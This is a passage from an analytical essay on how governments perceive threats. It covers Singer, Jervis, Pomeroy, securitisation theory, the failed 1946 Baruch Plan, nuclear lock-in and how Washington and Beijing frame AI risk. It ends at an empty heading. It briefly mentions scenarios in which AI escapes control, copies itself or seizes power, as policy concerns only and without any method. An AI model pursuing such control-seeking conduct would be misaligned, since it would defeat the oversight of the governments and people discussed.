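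The absence of a warning is harder to interpret, because a company can warn freely about a distant catastrophe and still say little about a fault in a product it is selling now. Pouget and colleagues warn that commercial and legal interests could affect which data companies share, so anyone who uses those data has to check them carefully. Checking requires access to the company's systems and records, which outside evaluators have so far mostly had only with the company's consent.

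## How states judge what threatens them

Scientists who warn of a danger usually explain what causes it and how much harm it could do. Diplomats, generals and intelligence analysts more often start by asking what another state could do to their country and whether it wants to. Political scientists have studied this kind of judgement, which they call threat perception, since the early Cold War. Their theories explain fairly well why the United States and China worry about each other's AI, but are much less useful for a danger that nobody intends.

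### Capability multiplied by intent

The simplest theory comes from the American political scientist J. David Singer, in *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958). Singer wanted to know why disarmament was so difficult. Governments kept their weapons because they distrusted one another, and distrusted one another partly because of the weapons. He summarised how officials judge an opponent in a formula:

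threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent.

Suppose officials score other countries from 0 to 1 on capability and hostile intent. They give a heavily armed ally 0.8 and 0.1, and a weaker enemy 0.3 and 0.6. Adding the scores gives both countries 0.9. Multiplying them gives the ally 0.08 and the enemy 0.18, so the weaker country seems more than twice as threatening. The multiplied scores fit how American officials see Britain, which has more nuclear warheads than North Korea but worries them far less.

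Multiplication also means that a danger with no hostile intent behind it scores zero, however destructive it is. An asteroid would score zero, as would an AI system that escaped the control of a company that meant no harm. If officials gave a future AI system 0.9 for capability and a rival government 0.6 for hostile intent, the rival's use of that system would score 0.54, while an accident with the same system would score zero. Officials who think this way will prepare for a Chinese or American AI attack and neglect loss of control, even if both could do the same damage.

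One way to make the formula work for AI is to treat the AI system as the opponent and estimate its intent. But officials would have to do this for systems that don't exist yet, and developers cannot reliably tell what goals their current systems have. The other way is to replace intent with probability, which makes the formula an ordinary calculation of risk.

Judging a threat this way requires a probability, and there may be no sound basis for one. Stein (2024), in *Radical uncertainty and pragmatism*, uses "risk" only for cases in which past events show how likely each outcome is. Under uncertainty, people know what could happen but not how likely it is, and her example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in the next decade. Under radical uncertainty, they do not even know all the possible outcomes. Officials dislike admitting that they don't know, and tend to offer numbers anyway. In 2011 President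 Obama asked his advisers whether Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound in Pakistan. One CIA team leader was 95 per cent certain, most others said about 80 per cent, and a few said as low as 30 or 40 per cent. Obama told them it was a coin toss, and later complained that the probabilities had disguised the uncertainty. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction disguise uncertainty in the same way.

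Stein recommends that leaders try a provisional response, watch what happens and adjust it, as she thinks the Biden administration did early in the war in Ukraine. This approach suits AI misuse better than loss of control of AI, which may leave governments no chance to adjust. Governments also can't avoid probabilities altogether. A finance ministry that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger were very unlikely, even if no one has estimated its probability.

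### How officials read an opponent

Even a real opponent's intentions are hard to observe. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that officials interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe. This is often sensible, since most ambiguous reports do mean what experience suggests, but it can lead to serious mistakes when the belief is out of date. In autumn 1973 Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. Analysts therefore assumed that the Egyptian troops massing along the Suez Canal were on exercise, and Egypt attacked on 6 October.

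Jervis also found that governments tend to see an opponent's actions as more centralised and better planned than they are, and to assume the opponent knows that the government's own intentions are peaceful. Jervis (1988) pointed out that leaders can err in either direction, by thinking a dangerous policy is safe or by becoming so convinced that war is coming that they see striking first as the only way to limit the damage.

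In *Threat perception in international crisis*, Cohen (1979) treated perception as the step between one state's action and another's reaction. A government will not mobilise against a threat it does not perceive, however good the evidence, as Israel found in 1973. It may also perceive a threat where none exists and take countermeasures against an opponent who means no harm. In November 1983, the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. NATO was not planning to attack, though historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger.

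In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt listed four things that make a state look threatening to nearly everybody: its overall power, how close it is, how much of its power it can use to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This helps explain why Western Europe allied with the United States against the Soviet Union after 1945, even though the United States was stronger. Soviet armies were close enough to invade, while American ones were across an ocean.

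Walt's additions work less well for AI. Distance offers little protection from a cyberattack, and a model that finds weaknesses in software can help repair or exploit them. Satellites can photograph tanks and, to some extent, data centres, but they can't show what a model can do. Cyber weapons already present this problem. Herbert Lin argues in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* that analysts with little hard information about a possible threat come under many kinds of pressure to assume the worst. If he is right, secrecy about AI will make each side overestimate the other at least some of the time.

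Janice Gross Stein's chapters on threat perception, the best known from 2013, describe how mental shortcuts and emotions affect all these judgements. One shortcut is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and one's own by circumstances. A government may therefore believe that it has to arm itself but that its rival is arming out of aggression. Negative emotions differ in their effects. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues (2003) found that people prompted to feel afraid gave higher estimates of the risk of terrorism than people prompted to feel angry.

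An article on E-International Relations objects that even the psychologists treat leaders as processors of information and ignore how it feels to be in danger at a given moment. That feeling may well matter in a crisis, but it is less clear how anyone would measure it or use it to predict what a leader will do.

### Does power make leaders feel safer?

Caleb Pomeroy argues in *The Damocles Delusion* (*International Organization*, 2025) that feeling powerful makes people more afraid, whereas most theories of international relations assume that a stronger state has less to fear. He borrowed the idea from experiments on bosses and subordinates, in which people with power paid less attention to others and relied more on gut feeling. Because gut feelings about foreign countries tend to be suspicious, he expected people who thought their country was strong to see more threats.

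In his two main experiments, volunteers imagined that they led a country whose neighbour was, or might be, developing nuclear weapons. All of them read that the neighbour, once armed, had a 10 per cent chance of eventually using the weapons against them. He varied their own country's strength and the chance that an attack on the nuclear sites would succeed. That chance was 90 per cent if their country was much stronger than its neighbour, 10 per cent if the two were equal and 5 per cent if theirs was much weaker.

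| Evidence | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with 880 adults in Beijing, July 2021 | Leading a much stronger country rather than an equal one | Perceived threat 0.25 points higher and support for attacking 0.26 points higher, on scales from 0 to 10 |
| Experiment with 1,434 American adults, May 2024 | Leading a much stronger country rather than a much weaker one | Belief that the neighbour was hostile 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale; support for attacking 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale |
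| Interviews with 245 members of the Russian elite, 2020 | A greater sense that Russia's power and influence had grown | More likely to see a threat from the United States (coefficient 0.76), NATO expansion (0.18) and Ukraine (0.18) |
| US foreign policy documents, 1945–1988, 142 million words | Words for American strength rather than weakness | Strength closer to words for threats from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong |

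(The Russian coefficients are not comparable with one another, because the question about the United States was yes or no and the others used five-point scales.)

For the documents, Pomeroy used a program that gives each word a position in a 300-dimensional space according to which words appear within six places of it. He then measured how close two words were by the cosine of the angle between their positions,

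cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Subtracting the result for words like "weak" from the result for words like "strong" showed which kept closer company with threats.

The results all link a state's own power to greater perceived threat, but the effects are small. In Beijing, power raised perceived threat by a fortieth of the scale. Among the Americans, it had a much larger effect on support for attacking, which is unsurprising because a strike is more attractive with a 90 per cent chance of success than with a 5 per cent chance. The other two studies only show correlations. Russians who trusted state television, for example, could have learned from it both that Russia was strong and that the West was hostile. Intelligence memos often discuss American strength and Soviet threats together because their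 purpose is to compare the two.

Pomeroy's explanation, that power works through gut feeling, has weaker support than the basic finding. One sign of intuitive thinking he used in the American experiment was agreement that risky military action now would be better than losses later. A careful planner with a 90 per cent chance of success might agree too. A separate experiment with 984 Americans is better evidence for part of the argument. Participants given 20 seconds to answer questions about China saw it as more threatening than those with no time limit. This shows that hurry increases suspicion, but it leaves open whether power makes people think hurriedly.

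The Chinese evidence for the explanation is also difficult to interpret. Pomeroy reports that power strengthened the effect of an existing belief that other countries are hostile to China. According to the regression table in Pomeroy's *Supplementary Appendix for The Damocles Delusion* (2024), the effect of power on perceived threat was

−1.26 + 1.95*b*,

where *b* is the strength of that belief, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Power therefore lowered perceived threat by 1.26 points at one end of the scale and raised it by 0.69 at the other. But the same table gives the belief itself a coefficient of −3.03 among people leading a country equal to its neighbour. Taken literally, those who expected more hostility saw less threat. If the scale ran in reverse, which would make more sense of that figure, then power weakened the effect of the belief instead of strengthening it. The journal published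 a one-page erratum to *The Damocles Delusion* (2025) on 22 May 2025. The appendix is dated December 2024, so anyone who relies on its exact figures should check them against the correction.

Pomeroy's results also conflict with earlier experiments by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero (2007), in which people who imagined leading the stronger country perceived less military threat. There are also other explanations for the anxieties of great powers. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that power lets the United States pursue expansive goals abroad, which its leaders then justify by exaggerating threats. According to the student newspaper SMU Daily Campus, the political scientist Stefano Recchia suggested at a talk by Pomeroy that powerful states may resent getting less recognition than they think they deserve.

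Pomeroy concludes that if the United States gains power relative to China, Americans will probably become more afraid of China. He thinks the worst case would be for both countries to believe they were ahead. The effects he measured are too small to justify giving up an advantage, since a weaker country could feel calmer and still be in more danger. But they are a reason to doubt that a government that wins the AI race will then feel safe enough to slow down.

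### Does a common danger unite rivals?

In 1987 President Reagan told the UN General Assembly that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced "an alien threat from outside this world". Many people hope that the threat from AI could unite states in the same way.

The idea has some experimental support. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma, divided them into two groups and had the groups compete until they were raiding each other's cabins. The researchers then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply. After several such problems the boys became much friendlier. But Sherif's team ran the camp and could make sure cooperation was the only way to get water. Governments facing a common danger can usually try to protect themselves separately, or leave the work to others.

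In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Rachel Myrick tested whether foreign threats bring America's political parties together. Many Americans believe that their parties became so hostile partly because the Soviet Union's collapse left them without a common enemy. A new threat might reunite the parties by giving both the same information about the enemy, or by reminding people that they are Americans first. Myrick analysed speeches in Congress to see whether security threats made the parties talk about foreign adversaries more similarly. She also used opinion polls to check whether threats made voters dislike the other party less, and ran an experiment that emphasised a threat from China. She found little evidence that threats united Americans in either way. How Americans responded to a threat depended largely on how divided their politics already was.

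If foreign threats do not reliably unite American political parties, which share a constitution and an army, it would be surprising if a shared danger easily united the United States and China. The comparison is limited because Myrick's evidence comes from one country and concerns parties rather than states.

Rival states have joined forces before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together from 1941, although they fell out soon after winning. COVID-19 also endangered everybody, but it made relations between the United States and China worse. Each government blamed the other for the pandemic. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 66 to 73 per cent between March and July 2020.

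As a shared threat, AI is more like COVID-19 than Nazi Germany. Soviet tanks made Britain safer because they were fighting the same enemy. When two rival countries develop AI, each country's projects are part of the danger they share, but each regards its own as protection from the other. If an AI system escaped and attacked both countries, they might see it as a common enemy, but by then it could be too late for cooperation to help.

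### What Washington and Beijing fear

Since January 2025, official US documents have mostly presented losing to China in AI as the main danger. In March 2025, US intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment that China almost certainly planned to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, subtitled *Winning the Race*. In his introduction, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

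The plan acknowledges that developers poorly understand how the most advanced AI systems work internally, and calls for research on how to interpret and control them. It also calls for the government to test whether such systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But it presents their unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence, and does not discuss human extinction.

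The Pentagon made the clearest official comparison of the two fears in January 2026. In a new AI strategy, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not fully do what people intend. The administration became more worried about misuse after the Mythos previews that spring, but it still treated loss of control inconsistently. For example, Trump's "hoax" remark came in the same month as the agreement with China on a channel for discussing AI incidents.

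Chinese official texts are more explicit about loss of control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists the risk that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from humans. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and monitoring AI's risks.

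China also fears the American lead, but its officials usually describe this as a fear of dependence. At the same Politburo meeting, Xi urged self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, which American export controls had made hard to buy. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) criticises "technological blockades" and a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation. The conference is an international organisation in Beijing that grew out of a Chinese government event. Mainly Chinese institutes wrote the report, though one of its two leaders was a Cambridge researcher. The report is therefore useful as a guide to views close to the government's, but it is not a statement of policy.

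American officials defend the chip controls as a precaution against a military threat, while Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold China back. Each government explains its own conduct by circumstances and the other's by bad intentions, much as Jervis and Stein would expect. One side may still be closer to the truth than the other. The controls could be a reasonable precaution and still convince Beijing that Washington is hostile.

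These texts do not show that China fears AI more than the United States does. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it for threats to the Communist Party's rule. China's rules for generative AI, for example, require its output to uphold "core socialist values". A country that is behind in AI also has an interest in promoting international rules, and the World Internet Conference's report proposes a system centred on the UN, where China has more influence than it has over American companies.

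The actions of China and the United States suggest that competition matters more to both than the risk of losing control of AI. In August 2025 China's cabinet set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The Chinese framework that warns of AI seizing control has no legal force. The American plan focused far more on removing regulations and building data centres than on controlling AI systems. Neither government has used the law to hold back its own AI development out of fear of losing control.

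### Governments with other priorities

Most states are not in the AI race and have little reason to judge AI by who is winning it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examined 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements from ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, as well as the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the Union. It rated each country's documents on how strongly they promoted development and how much attention they gave to safety.

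All 13 national strategies strongly emphasise development. Nigeria links AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. On safety, Iluobe and Selvan rated two strategies high (Nigeria's and Morocco's), four medium to high, one medium and six low. Leaders' public statements sometimes differed from the strategies. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' statements scored low. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI."

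When African governments did discuss dangers, they mostly raised disinformation, biased algorithms, threats to privacy, cybercrime and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these proximate risks. They found very little discussion of structural risks, such as AI concentrating power in a few countries or companies, weakening democracy or pursuing goals of its own.

The two researchers assigned the ratings using their own judgement, and the statements came from occasions where AI was the main subject, so the study cannot show how governments rank AI against food prices or electricity. Near-term and structural risks are also hard to separate. Kenya's strategy names "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms as problems. Iluobe and Selvan mention these among the near-term concerns, but they closely resemble worries about concentrated power and dependence on foreigners. African governments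 may be more concerned about structural risks than the study suggests, but describe them in terms of development and sovereignty.

Iluobe and Selvan accept poverty as only part of the explanation for these priorities. A government that cannot supply reliable electricity has good reason to spend its money on that before it studies misaligned superintelligence. But they point out that many of the dangers are already present in Africa, including attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. They also cite research finding that technology companies help decide which issues governments treat as urgent. Familiarity probably matters as well, since biased algorithms and stolen data fit into existing laws.

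Another explanation, from Pomeroy's theory, is that leaders of weaker states see fewer threats. The African documents do not test this, and a simpler explanation is that an African government says little about loss of control because it could do almost nothing about it alone. Africa accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. An African government can pass a privacy law by itself, but it would need the cooperation of the United States, China and a handful of companies to reduce the risk from their most advanced systems.

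## What happens when a danger is treated as a security matter

A government that treats a problem as a matter of national security can usually spend more on it, keep more of it secret and override more objections. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe therefore want governments to treat AI this way. But a government that does so may try to protect its own country from rivals and, in doing so, make the catastrophe more likely.

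### Who speaks, and who has to agree

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, argues that a problem becomes a security matter only when someone with enough standing presents it as a threat to survival and the people whose consent matters accept this. The book calls this process securitisation. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and the US government responded with a war in Afghanistan, secret surveillance and detention without trial. About 42,000 people died on American roads that year, but the government made no comparable response.

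Securitisation theory has four parts. The securitising actor makes the claim, and is usually a political leader but can be a general, a scientist or a campaigner. The referent object is whatever the actor says must survive, such as a state or a way of life. The audience is whoever must accept the claim, often a legislature or the voters. The fourth part is the extraordinary measures, which the audience would reject in normal times but will permit if it accepts the claim. Until the audience accepts it, the claim is only a "securitising move".

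The Iraq war shows how much the response to a claimed threat depends on the audience. In 2002 President George W. Bush said that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction threatened the United States, and in October Congress authorised him to use force. The UN Security Council heard much the same case in February 2003 and was not persuaded. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and found no such weapons.

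By design, securitisation theory does not address whether a threat is real. In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones objects to this, following the political theorist Rita Floyd, who thinks emergency measures can be justified only against a threat that really exists. That seems right as ethics, but it gives little guidance on AI, because experts dispute whether the threat exists.

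Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, describe securitization theory as an attempt to explain how a problem comes to be treated as a security matter, what people commit themselves to when they accept that treatment, and how a particular policy becomes possible. The theory may explain the first better than the last. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that the theory explains well why AI has reached the security agenda but explains little about what each system of government then does. In China, for example, officials treat threats as challenges to social stability and national development, which leads to broad regulation centred on the state.

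People also accept some claims of danger more readily than others. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that commercial uses of AI are hard to securitise because people's direct experience of them competes with abstract talk of threats. Nobody has used a superintelligence, so stories about one meet less resistance. The paper counts American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a successful securitisation.

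Wæver was wary of securitisation. Emergencies cut debate short and favour the armed forces and the intelligence services, so he generally preferred to return problems to ordinary politics, a process he called desecuritisation. Much of the work on AI safety, such as technical standards and company audits, already belongs to ordinary politics and does not need to be treated as an emergency.

### When humanity is the thing to be protected

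In 2009 Buzan and Wæver extended the theory to macrosecuritisation, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. Their main examples were the Cold War and the "war on terror", each of which gave many countries a common enemy and a way to rank their local quarrels. Attempts to treat all of humanity as the thing to be protected had been much less successful. They wrote that the level of humanity "has rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale", meaning states and nations (quoted in Lewis-Jones).

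Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, tried to explain why. He finished his dissertation shortly before he died in a fire in Montreal in March 2023, aged 35. The memorial page *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* reprints its abstract, which contains an argument in five steps:

1. Human beings can now destroy their civilisation or their species in several ways, and the number of ways is growing.
2. No world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers together decide whether the world acts.
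3. Two accounts of the danger compete for their leaders' support. In one, the technology threatens humanity, and all states must restrain themselves. In the other, a rival threatens the nation, and the nation must stay ahead.
4. Which account prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, on the power and interests of the domestic groups promoting each account, and on what leaders believe about the threat.
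5. When the national account prevails, the great powers fear one another more than they fear the danger, and they fail to take the measures that would protect everybody.

Sears examined ten cases to see whether the great powers had agreed that a danger threatened humanity and required extraordinary action. He counted nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests) as at least partial successes. The failures were the attempt to control atomic energy internationally in the 1940s, the later campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent calls to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI. He studied three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

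In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2023) questions how Sears coded his cases. The Biological Weapons Convention is an odd case to count as a success, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Sears also left out the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which looks like a clear case of agreement between great powers.

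Both objections point to the same ambiguity about what counts as success. Sears defined failure as states responding too weakly to reduce the danger sufficiently. By that definition the convention failed, at least for its first 20 years, but he seems to have counted it as a success because the great powers agreed to it. If success means that the great powers agreed, then the finding that agreement between great powers determines success is nearly true by definition. The claim that remains informative is that leaders' choice between the two accounts comes first and helps to produce the agreement or the rivalry.

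Researchers disagree about whether any attempt to present a danger as a threat to humanity has succeeded. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) reviews the many attempts concerning nuclear weapons and climate change and concludes that none has succeeded so far.

### The attempt to control atomic energy

The best-documented of the failures Sears describes began before the atomic bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control of atomic weapons, because he expected an arms race otherwise. That September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

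After Hiroshima, governments began to take the idea seriously. The United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission on atomic energy in November 1945, and the Soviet Union agreed in December. The General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution, in January 1946, and asked it for plans to eliminate atomic weapons from national armouries.

To work out what the American government should propose, Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, set up a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity project in Tennessee. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, contributed many of the ideas. The group concluded that a ban with inspectors would not work, because the same mines and plants could serve a power station or a weapon, and inspectors would have to guess at the owners' intentions. Their report,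 published in March 1946, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb, leaving countries only safer activities such as medical research. The authority would spread its plants around the world. If a country seized those on its territory, everybody would know at once, and the others would have their own plants and perhaps a year to respond.

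President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan. Baruch kept the international authority but insisted on punishing violators and on removing the veto that the five permanent members of the Security Council could otherwise use to escape punishment. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal that put disarmament first.

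| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority | Each state |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a later stage, left to negotiation | Once controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| How others detect cheating | The authority runs the plants and looks for secret ones | The same | Not specified at first |
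| What happens to a violator | Other states have warning and can respond | Certain punishment, with no veto | Punishment under its own national law; the veto stays |

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan called for foreigners to survey Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. On 1 July, with the talks just under way, the United States tested an atomic bomb in the Pacific. That month Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The commission approved the main points of Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet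 Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that the American terms were unfair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States would still have known how to build bombs after giving up its own, while the Soviet Union would have promised not to learn. Acheson thought that Baruch's clause on punishment made Soviet refusal almost certain.

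Other historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any terms. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so Baruch's additions can't have made him want one, though they did give him a respectable reason to refuse. A milder American offer would probably have led to longer talks and less bitterness, but not to a treaty.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose history of the plan Hatz summarises, blame a wider set of causes: the emerging Cold War, concern about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* develops a further explanation based on the system of sovereign states, in which no government can rely on a higher authority to protect it if an agreement fails.

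Sears's account fits Washington better than Moscow. American officials argued openly about which danger was greater. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the departing secretary of war, advised Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly and offer to share control, while the navy secretary, James Forrestal, wanted to keep the bomb as American property. Forrestal's side gradually prevailed. Moscow had no comparable argument, because scientists worked under the head of the secret police and only Stalin had to be persuaded.

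### How the world came to keep the bomb

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to examine how a technology that could destroy civilisation is adopted and then becomes almost impossible to give up.

The article argues that international control was not adopted because too few people agreed on the danger in time. Leading scientists and many politicians called for such control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was obvious, armed forces, alliances and industries had grown up around the bomb. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and more than 30,000 twenty years later. The article treats this as an example of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge: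 people can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what harm it will do, changing it is hard. Walker (2020) calls this resistance to change nuclear embeddedness.

One explanation for why states keep nuclear weapons is that each generation enjoys most of the benefit and leaves most of the expected harm to other countries and later generations. Many people believe that the weapons make major wars rarer but would make a war far worse if deterrence failed. Even a small yearly chance of failure adds up. If it were 0.5 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the risk would be about 2 per cent over a president's four-year term, 14 per cent over 30 years and 63 per cent over 200 years. Keeping the weapons may therefore look reasonable to each generation until a war breaks out. Surveys are consistent with this explanation. Many Americans and Russians have told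 pollsters that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seems distant and they see nothing they can do about it.

The article concludes that reliance on nuclear weapons leads to catastrophe in the long run. That follows only if the yearly risk stays above some minimum. If the risk started at 0.5 per cent a year and halved every decade, the total for all time would be only about 10 per cent. Lock-in also has exceptions. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, and the world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since the 1980s. But none of the great powers, the states that could end civilisation, has disarmed.

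The article's author thinks the same logic probably applies to cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, but is less sure that it applies to AI. Researchers often describe superintelligence as a danger that has to be overcome only once. If its makers succeed in giving it safe goals, the risk is over, whereas the risk from nuclear weapons lasts as long as the weapons do. The author doubts that the difference is so clear, because making AI safe could be a long and messy process, and a solution might not last. The author also borrows an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone. In the analogy, AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes, and nobody knows which rung that is. At every rung, a company that cares little about the future will be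 tempted to climb one more.

### What the bomb can teach about AI

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common, and Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Some recommend a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Others recommend "Chips for Peace", a proposal modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Under Chips for Peace, participating states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits and deny advanced chips to states outside the arrangement.

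Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons point out that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI development, AI is harder to detect, and people disagree much more about what it could do. These are good reasons not to copy nuclear institutions. But Hatz argues that most of the 43 works don't depend on the two technologies being very similar. Some borrow only concepts, or use a nuclear failure as a warning. Others use the plans of 1946 as proof that serious officials once considered giving up a decisive weapon, which makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss.

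The history of nuclear weapons suggests that secrecy is hard to maintain. Before the war, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues not to publish research on nuclear fission, but Katja Grace, who studied the episode, found that he had limited success at best. Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, which Soviet spies infiltrated despite extraordinary security. He concluded that AI companies should not put off safety research until they are about to build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave them very little time. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy harms deliberation within governments and trust between them.

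### Whether America must win

The most influential recent attempt to make AI a matter of American national security came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. "Superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win," he wrote in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. He argued that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and then improve itself very quickly, and that the leading country would gain a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. He expected the US government to take over AI development in something like a new Manhattan Project, and urged AI companies to protect their models from Chinese spies in the meantime.

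Critics who apply Sears's theory accuse Aschenbrenner of helping to create the race he claims to describe. One counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to AI's danger to humanity, while three referred to a race with China. The critics argue that once officials see leadership in AI as essential to the nation's survival, they will no longer consider a pause or a joint international project. They also doubt that the winner would slow down. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat resigned because it had become clear in late 1944 that Germany was not close to having one, but almost none of his colleagues did the same.

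Word counts are weak evidence, and Aschenbrenner devoted a long chapter to keeping superintelligent systems under control. His best argument is that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of that lead to work on safety, while one with a rival just behind cannot. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues provide some support for this, as they modelled technology races and found closely matched competitors especially dangerous. But the argument assumes that the country will keep its lead and that its leaders will feel secure enough to use it for safety. Ord's reading of the Manhattan Project casts doubt on the first assumption, and Pomeroy's experiments on power and fear cast doubt on the second.

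Aschenbrenner's critics also think that agreement should be easier than in 1946, because neither side has a superintelligence yet, whereas the Soviet Union was asked to forgo a weapon that the United States already had. If neither side can be sure of winning, both may prefer that nobody races. If a superintelligence could cancel out nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner believes, a rival would have strong reason to attack before it was finished, which is another argument for an early agreement. Agreement becomes harder as either side grows confident that it is ahead.

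In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI. The US government has so far adopted the language of such a program more fully than the plan, and two years later private companies still owned the leading American systems.

Britain made the change of language explicit in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. Some researchers saw the renaming and narrower focus as a retreat from concern about bias and other everyday harms, or as a gesture to the new Trump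 administration.

The new name is weak evidence of securitisation in the strict sense, because the government did not ask anyone to accept an emergency measure. The institute also continued to work on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The word "security" may have protected that work when "safety" had become unfashionable. Still, the word directs officials' attention towards criminals and hostile states, and away from faults in a domestic company's systems.

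### Who speaks for humanity

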